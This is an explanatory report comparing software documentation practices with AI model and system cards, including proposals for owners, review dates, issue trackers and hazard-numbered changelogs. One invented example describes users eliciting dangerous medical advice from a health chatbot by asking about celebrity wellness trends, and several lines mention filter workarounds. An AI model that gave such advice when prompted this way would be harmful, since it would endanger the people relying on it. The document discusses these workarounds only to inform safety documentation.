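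Regular pay has allowed Open Web Docs to do long projects. Over more than two years, its staff reviewed MDN's entire reference section for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Few volunteers would take on a job that large, and a six-month grant wouldn't cover it. Because Open Web Docs still has funding, it isn't evidence of what happens to documentation when the money stops.

### MDN during a browser release

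Firefox 147 is a good example of how paid staff and volunteers keep documentation up to date with a release. Mozilla publishes a beta of each new Firefox version for testing before releasing it to the public. Web developers will soon want to know which features they can use in the new version, so the documentation on MDN has to change at about the same time as the browser.

- During the beta: Open Web Docs staff collect information about the features that the new version supports and submit changes to MDN's browser data. Another maintainer, who may be a volunteer or work for a company such as Google or Microsoft, reviews them.
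- By the public release: the new data is ready for the tables on MDN and on Can I Use, a separate site where developers check browser support.
- For a completely new feature: somebody also has to write a page explaining it. The company that makes the browser often does this.
- If nobody writes the page: the feature appears on a public list of missing pages, which Open Web Docs created in 2024. Staff or volunteers can then pick it up.

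Open Web Docs updated the data during the beta period for all 28 browser releases it covered in 2025, including Firefox 147. A Microsoft employee said the data also helped the company write release notes for its browser, Edge.

The explanatory pages had been much less reliable. When Open Web Docs worked through its list in 2025, with help from a volunteer, it wrote more than 650 missing reference pages. Tan's program would not have found these gaps, because it can only check names already in the documentation.

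## How paid software documentation works and how model cards compare

A software company can make documentation part of someone's job, which a volunteer project usually can't. Some companies employ technical writers, who specialise in explaining software to its users, but more often engineers document the code they write. In *Tech Writing* (2023), part of a survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, 12% of respondents said they did some technical writing, but only 10% of that group worked as technical writers. The survey is mainly for programmers, so it probably missed many full-time writers.

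### How Google's engineers document their code

The documentation chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes the company's practice in the late 2010s. Google had too few technical writers for all its teams, so it used to assign them to the projects it considered most important. This gave engineers a bad incentive, because they could avoid writing documentation if their project became important enough. Google also found that most teams wrote good documents for themselves and needed help mainly when writing for other people. It concluded that technical writers should concentrate on documents for readers outside the team that built the software.

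Engineers write the rest, and Google has had most success when they treat documentation like code:

- They keep the text in the same repository as the code where possible, so one version history covers both.
- They change the text and the code together, which lets a reviewer compare them. The same rule appears in Chromium's *Documentation Best Practices*, a guide for people who work on the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser.
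- Each document has a named owner, who is responsible for keeping it correct.
- Many documents carry a "freshness date", the day when someone last reviewed them. If nobody touches a document for a set time, such as three months, the owner gets a reminder by email.

A freshness date takes little effort to add, but it proves only that someone changed the date. Google makes a false date slightly harder to enter, because a colleague has to review any change to a document in the code repository.

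A page without an owner can go unread for years. When Google retired an internal wiki, it found that nobody had viewed or updated around 90% of the documents in the previous few months. Some were probably harmless, but an engineer could still find a wrong one and trust it. Google therefore recommends that anyone who finds a broken page without an owner at least add a warning.

For important documents, Google recommends three reviews: one by an expert for accuracy, one by somebody new to the subject for clarity, and one by a writer for consistency. But documentation at Google is "not yet a first-class citizen", according to the chapter. Engineers there accept that every code change needs a test, but feel much less strongly about documentation. Unlike a test, which soon helps the programmer who wrote it, a document mostly helps other people later.

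### Common problems in software documentation

In *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled*, Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues (2019) classified the documentation problems people report. They read a sample of 878 emails, forum threads, issues and pull requests, mostly from open source projects, and found 824 relevant. Of the 485 about a document's content, 55% reported missing information, 39% outdated information and 15% errors. Some reported more than one kind of problem.

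Half of the errors that the researchers could trace to a type of document were in code examples. Readers often found these errors by trying the example. One user copied code from a manual, ran it and got a syntax error. Other mistakes could do more damage. The manual for acid-state, a tool for storing data, said users could safely remove a folder, but doing so could have permanently destroyed their data.

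In a follow-up, *Software Documentation*, Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 software professionals, 125 of them at one multinational automation technology company. In the part about documentation problems, 88% of participants considered lack of clarity an important problem, 69% missing documentation for new features, and 65% lack of time to write. One complained that the documentation team got involved "only at the last moment before the release". Participants suggested giving documentation its own budget and adding it to the release checklist. Paying people to write documentation evidently doesn't solve the shortage of time if managers leave the writing until the end, though another company's staff might have answered differently.

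### Getting a draft reviewed

Employing a technical writer doesn't guarantee that experts will check the text. Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Set of Eyes*, interviewed 31 technical writers from different organisations, who described five kinds of review:

- Self review: the writer tries each step in the software and checks the wording.
- Technical review: the engineers who built a feature look for errors and gaps.
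- Editorial review: other writers check the style and structure, and managers may look for legal problems.
- Play testing: someone who didn't work on the document follows it from start to finish.
- Feedback after publication: users and support staff report missing steps or pages they couldn't find.

Many teams skip some of these. Only 13 of the 31 writers mentioned play testing, for example, although the researchers didn't ask everyone about it.

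The writers have no power to make colleagues take part. Some engineers approve a document after reading little more than its headings. One interviewee called reviews of a senior colleague's work a "rubber stamp", because the colleague knew parts of the product better than the reviewer did. Another said they got one week to write an 86-page guide, when the developers had finished about 90% of the product. Anthropic's system card specialist, who must get drafts from researchers but has no authority over them, may face some of the same problems.

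To get better reviews, some writers ask for help early and ask each reviewer specific questions. One publicly embarrasses people who haven't replied by naming them in a Slack channel with about 150 members, including the chief technology officer. This may get an answer, but it can't make anyone read carefully. The effort also goes almost entirely unrecorded. A project tracker may show that someone approved a page, but not that the writer spent three days chasing them.

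Bhat and colleagues heard only from experienced writers, mostly from companies that invest in documentation. Engineers might have complained that the documents were too long or the requests too frequent. Teams without a technical writer may have less formal reviews or none.

### How AI has changed technical writers' work

In a survey of more than 1,100 people who work on documentation, 76% regularly used AI, up 16 percentage points from a year earlier, according to GitBook's *The State of Docs Report 2026 is live! Here are the highlights* (2026). Of these users, 56% (about 43% of all respondents) spent less time writing and more time editing and reviewing.

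GitBook sells documentation software with AI features, so its respondents may be unusually keen on AI. The Content Wrangler, a website for technical writers, found lower regular use in its 2026 survey, in which 50% of respondents used AI regularly, 28% occasionally, and 12% only in experiments. Nearly half of the roughly 400 respondents had worked in the field for more than 21 years. Both surveys suggest that AI use is widespread, but The Content Wrangler warns that many teams lack rules for which tasks AI may do and who must check the result.

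Most of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed didn't trust AI to review their documents. Security rules often stopped them from giving it the internal records it needed, and it sometimes approved a text without detecting what was missing. The newest models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't check a document against records they can't access.

AI's effect on employment is less clear. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay for technical writers at $90,390 in May 2025 and expects employment to grow by 1% between 2025 and 2035. An earlier edition of its *Technical Writers* page gave $91,670 for May 2024 and expected growth of 4% between 2023 and 2033. Median pay fell by 1.4% in a year, before adjusting for inflation. AI may have contributed, but these figures can't separate its effect from other causes.

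A few companies have made large cuts. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reports that the data company Snowflake cut about 70 jobs in March 2026, mainly from its technical documentation team. Snowflake said it was reorganising to fit its long-term strategy. If other companies keep fewer writers and use AI to produce more text, each remaining writer will have more to check.

### Volunteer projects, software companies and AI developers

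The table compares typical practice, and individual projects and companies vary a lot.

| | Volunteer projects | Paid software teams | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Programmers and other volunteers, sometimes a writer on a grant | Engineers, with technical writers for some documents | Researchers, with a specialist editor at some companies |
| What triggers the work | A new feature, repeated questions or a volunteer's interest | A new feature, a release date or a support problem | A model release, a legal duty or a fixed reporting date |
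| Who reviews | Maintainers, when they have time | Engineers, other writers and managers | Colleagues and a senior official, sometimes outside testers |
| How readers report errors | Public issues and proposed edits | Support tickets, page comments and forums | Often general support; public discussions for many open-weight models |
| How the project or company tracks versions | Public commit history | Version control, often private | Changelogs, addenda and new cards; commit history on Hugging Face |
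| Who gets credit | People named in the commit history or a table of contributors | Sometimes a named owner; little credit for coordination | Usually the company |
| What happens when the text is wrong | Users fail at a task, then complain or give up | Users fail, and the company may pay for extra support or lose customers | Readers may misjudge a risk without noticing; a few false statements can lead to fines |

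The biggest difference is in how readers discover errors. A software user who follows a wrong instruction often finds out within minutes. A reader of a system card usually can't rerun the test, because the company hasn't published the questions, the grading method or the model snapshot. Even with all of these, one run may not be enough to check a claim, since many of a card's claims are about how often something happens.

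Suppose a card reports that a model mishandles 2% of a certain kind of request, but the true figure is 4%. A reader who tries 50 such requests can expect one failure if the card is right and two if it is wrong, which is too small a difference to show which rate is correct. A reliable check would take about 500 requests, and the reader would have to grade the answers the same way the company did.

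Some errors are easier for readers to catch, such as two figures that contradict each other. Readers can also repeat public tests on an open-weight model. But if a company misreports a staff survey or a review of its training records, probably nobody outside the company will notice. So a lack of complaints is weaker evidence of accuracy for a system card than for a manual.

The other big difference is that a company also judges its own conduct in a system card, giving its reasons for thinking that it tested the model properly and was right to release it. A manual mostly explains how to use the product. When a technical writer finds a mismatch between the manual and the software, the company can fix either one, and Aghajani and colleagues found cases of both. But if a system card's editor finds that a safety test was too weak, the company may have to delay the launch or admit the weakness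 in public.

Software companies have a commercial interest in their manuals too. One interviewed writer said reviewers check whether a text promises too much, because that could create legal problems. But the claims in a manual are usually about what the product can do, which customers will discover for themselves.

Software practices can help keep a card consistent with the company's own records. They can't show that the records are complete or that the company's judgement was sound, so the card would still need outside review.

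### Owners and review dates for model cards

Naming an owner would be the easiest practice to adopt. A short model card needs one owner, while a long system card probably needs one for each section and another for the whole document. The company could keep the names private and publish only the date of the last check.

Regularly checking short cards takes a modest amount of time. Google DeepMind lists 53 cards on its index page. Checking each one for an hour every three months would take 212 hours a year, or a little over five working weeks. System cards would take longer, since reading an average one takes about two hours before any checking.

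The main obstacle is that an owner may be unable to confirm old claims, because the people who ran a test may have left or the company may have replaced the testing software. The owner can still check whether the model is available, whether its safeguards have changed and whether anyone has reported an error. Once the company withdraws a model, a final note with the date would be enough.

A public review date would be useful even if nothing in the text had changed. For example, it would let readers of Google DeepMind's cards for older Gemma models see whether anyone had checked those cards recently.

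### Reviewing the card with each change

An AI developer could also copy the rule that code and documentation change together. Anyone adding a new snapshot or safeguard to a product would first have to update the model card or confirm that it was still correct.

Finding outdated claims is much harder in a model card than in a manual for ordinary software. A programmer who renames a setting can search the manual for the old name. A new snapshot of a model may differ from the last one in billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular sentence in the card. Staff have to rerun the tests to find out which claims are still true, and this takes computing power and expert time.

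Safeguards would be a better place to start, because staff can often describe a change to a filter in a few sentences. The rule still shouldn't delay an urgent fix. Anthropic changed a safeguard in Fable 5 within two days of release, and making customers wait for new wording would have helped nobody. The company could let urgent changes go ahead and require the card to be updated within a few days.

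For a new snapshot, a developer could rerun the automatic tests that take little effort and list the more demanding ones it hadn't repeated, so readers would know which results were old. If the developer updates a model every month, though, even these reruns and the reviews of their results could take a lot of time.

### Public issue trackers

A public issue tracker would let readers see known errors before the company corrected them. It would also keep people from reporting the same error twice and show how long each correction took. Many open-weight models already have something similar on Hugging Face. Commercial software teams are less of a precedent because, as one participant told Bhat and colleagues, few companies make their documentation open source.

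Somebody would have to sort the reports, and a popular chatbot could attract thousands of complaints unrelated to its model card. Requiring a page number and the disputed sentence would filter out many of these. AI could group duplicates, but it also makes plausible, incorrect reports much easier to write.

The harder problems with a public list of reports are safety and law. A reader might explain how to get around a safeguard, so the company would need a private address for dangerous details. Lawyers might worry that an open report of a false statement would later show that the company knew it was false. That is a reason to answer reports quickly, but some companies may prefer not to have a public list.

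### Automatic checks before publication

Software teams use programs to check for broken links, banned words and faulty code examples. Some of the writers interviewed have a publishing system that blocks a page from going online until they fix the problems. A program can also follow the steps in a manual and report any that fail.

A similar program for system cards could compare every number with a table of approved results, and every risk level in the summary with the one in the full assessment. It would probably have caught the wrong risk level in the Fable 5 summary, but not the wrong HealthBench scores in the GPT-6 Astra card if the table of results had come from the same faulty test.

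The checks also need maintenance. In the interviews, the person who championed a tool often ended up maintaining it. One writer preferred commercial software because colleagues could call its support line if the writer left. An AI developer would first have to get many research teams to record their results in one format. This would probably take the most work, but it would also help the company beyond the model card, because staff would spend less time looking for the latest score.

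Language models can check things that a simple rule can't, such as whether two sections use a term the same way. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Mythos Preview could read the internal discussions, which avoided one weakness that the technical writers had described.

### Cards with a running record of fixes

*Blueprints of Trust*, by five employees of the software company Red Hat, proposes a card that works more like software release notes. The "Hazard-Aware System Card" describes how a system works, lists its known hazards and safeguards, and keeps a dated record of the safety and security problems that the developer has fixed. AI developers' current changelogs mostly record corrections to the text of their documentation, while this one would also record changes to the system and the problems behind them.

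Each safety problem would have a number, such as ASH-2025-0142, where ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard". The format follows CVE, a public numbering system for security flaws that lets different companies refer to the same flaw without confusion.

The proposal gives an invented example, a health chatbot whose card is at version 1.2:

1. The company notices a sudden rise in complaints. Users can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends.
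2. Staff identify this as a new variant of a known hazard and give it a number.
3. Engineers make a safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions. They also instruct the chatbot to refer people to a medical professional when wellness trends come up.
4. The company publishes version 1.3 of the card, with the date, the hazard number, a summary of the fix and the parts of the card that changed.

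A hospital that had used the earlier version could then check its records for bad advice. But the example entry leaves out how often the trick worked before and after the fix, so the hospital couldn't tell how much safer the chatbot had become. The entry also links to an internal incident report that outsiders couldn't open. Adding both success rates and a short public account of the incident would make the entry much more useful.

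To limit the work, the Red Hat paper proposes having software assemble most of the card while the company builds the system. A script would collect details such as version numbers, test results and filter settings and put them into a standard template. It could produce a full version for staff and a shorter one for the public. Another program could block a release if the card lacked a security contact or didn't say what the company had done about a listed hazard.

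Such a program can check that someone has filled in a field, but not that the fix works. People also have to decide whether a hundred complaints describe one hazard or several, and write an explanation that customers can understand. This work would probably account for most of the continuing cost.

The paper discusses two further obstacles. Companies may fear that a detailed card will help competitors, and attackers could learn from descriptions of past failures. The paper recommends publishing the general hazard and the fix while sharing the exact method of attack only with trusted people. It also calls for a central body to assign the hazard numbers. Until one exists, each company would issue its own, which the paper admits could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion.

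Red Hat has produced a system card for "Ask Red Hat", a chatbot for its subscribers. According to Red Hat, the card covers the chatbot's main components, data sources, purpose and limits. A company can therefore produce a card for a fairly small product, but a company such as OpenAI, with many models and frequent updates, would have much more to record. There seems to be no study yet of whether customers use these records.

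### The comparison with security advisories

A security advisory is a notice in which a supplier describes a flaw in its own product, names the affected versions and explains how to get the fix. It is probably the closest equivalent in ordinary software to a company admitting a fault in a system card. Suppliers have a strong practical reason to publish advisories, because customers who don't know about a flaw may not install the update.

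Outsiders who find a flaw often keep it secret for an agreed period so the supplier can prepare a fix. The Red Hat authors argue that openness has led people to find more flaws in open source software and fix them faster, but they work for an open source company and give no figures. The system does at least show that suppliers can report faults regularly without telling attackers everything.

The same approach would suit specific failures of an AI product, such as a way around a filter. It fits less well when a company can reduce a problem but not remove it. A security update may close a flaw completely, whereas new training might lower the share of dangerous answers from 10% to 2%. In that case, the company should give both figures in its advisory and not call the problem fixed.

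Advisories also work partly because someone else may publish a flaw if the supplier doesn't. Outsiders can likewise publish a trick that works on a public chatbot, but not a worrying test result that only the company's staff have seen.
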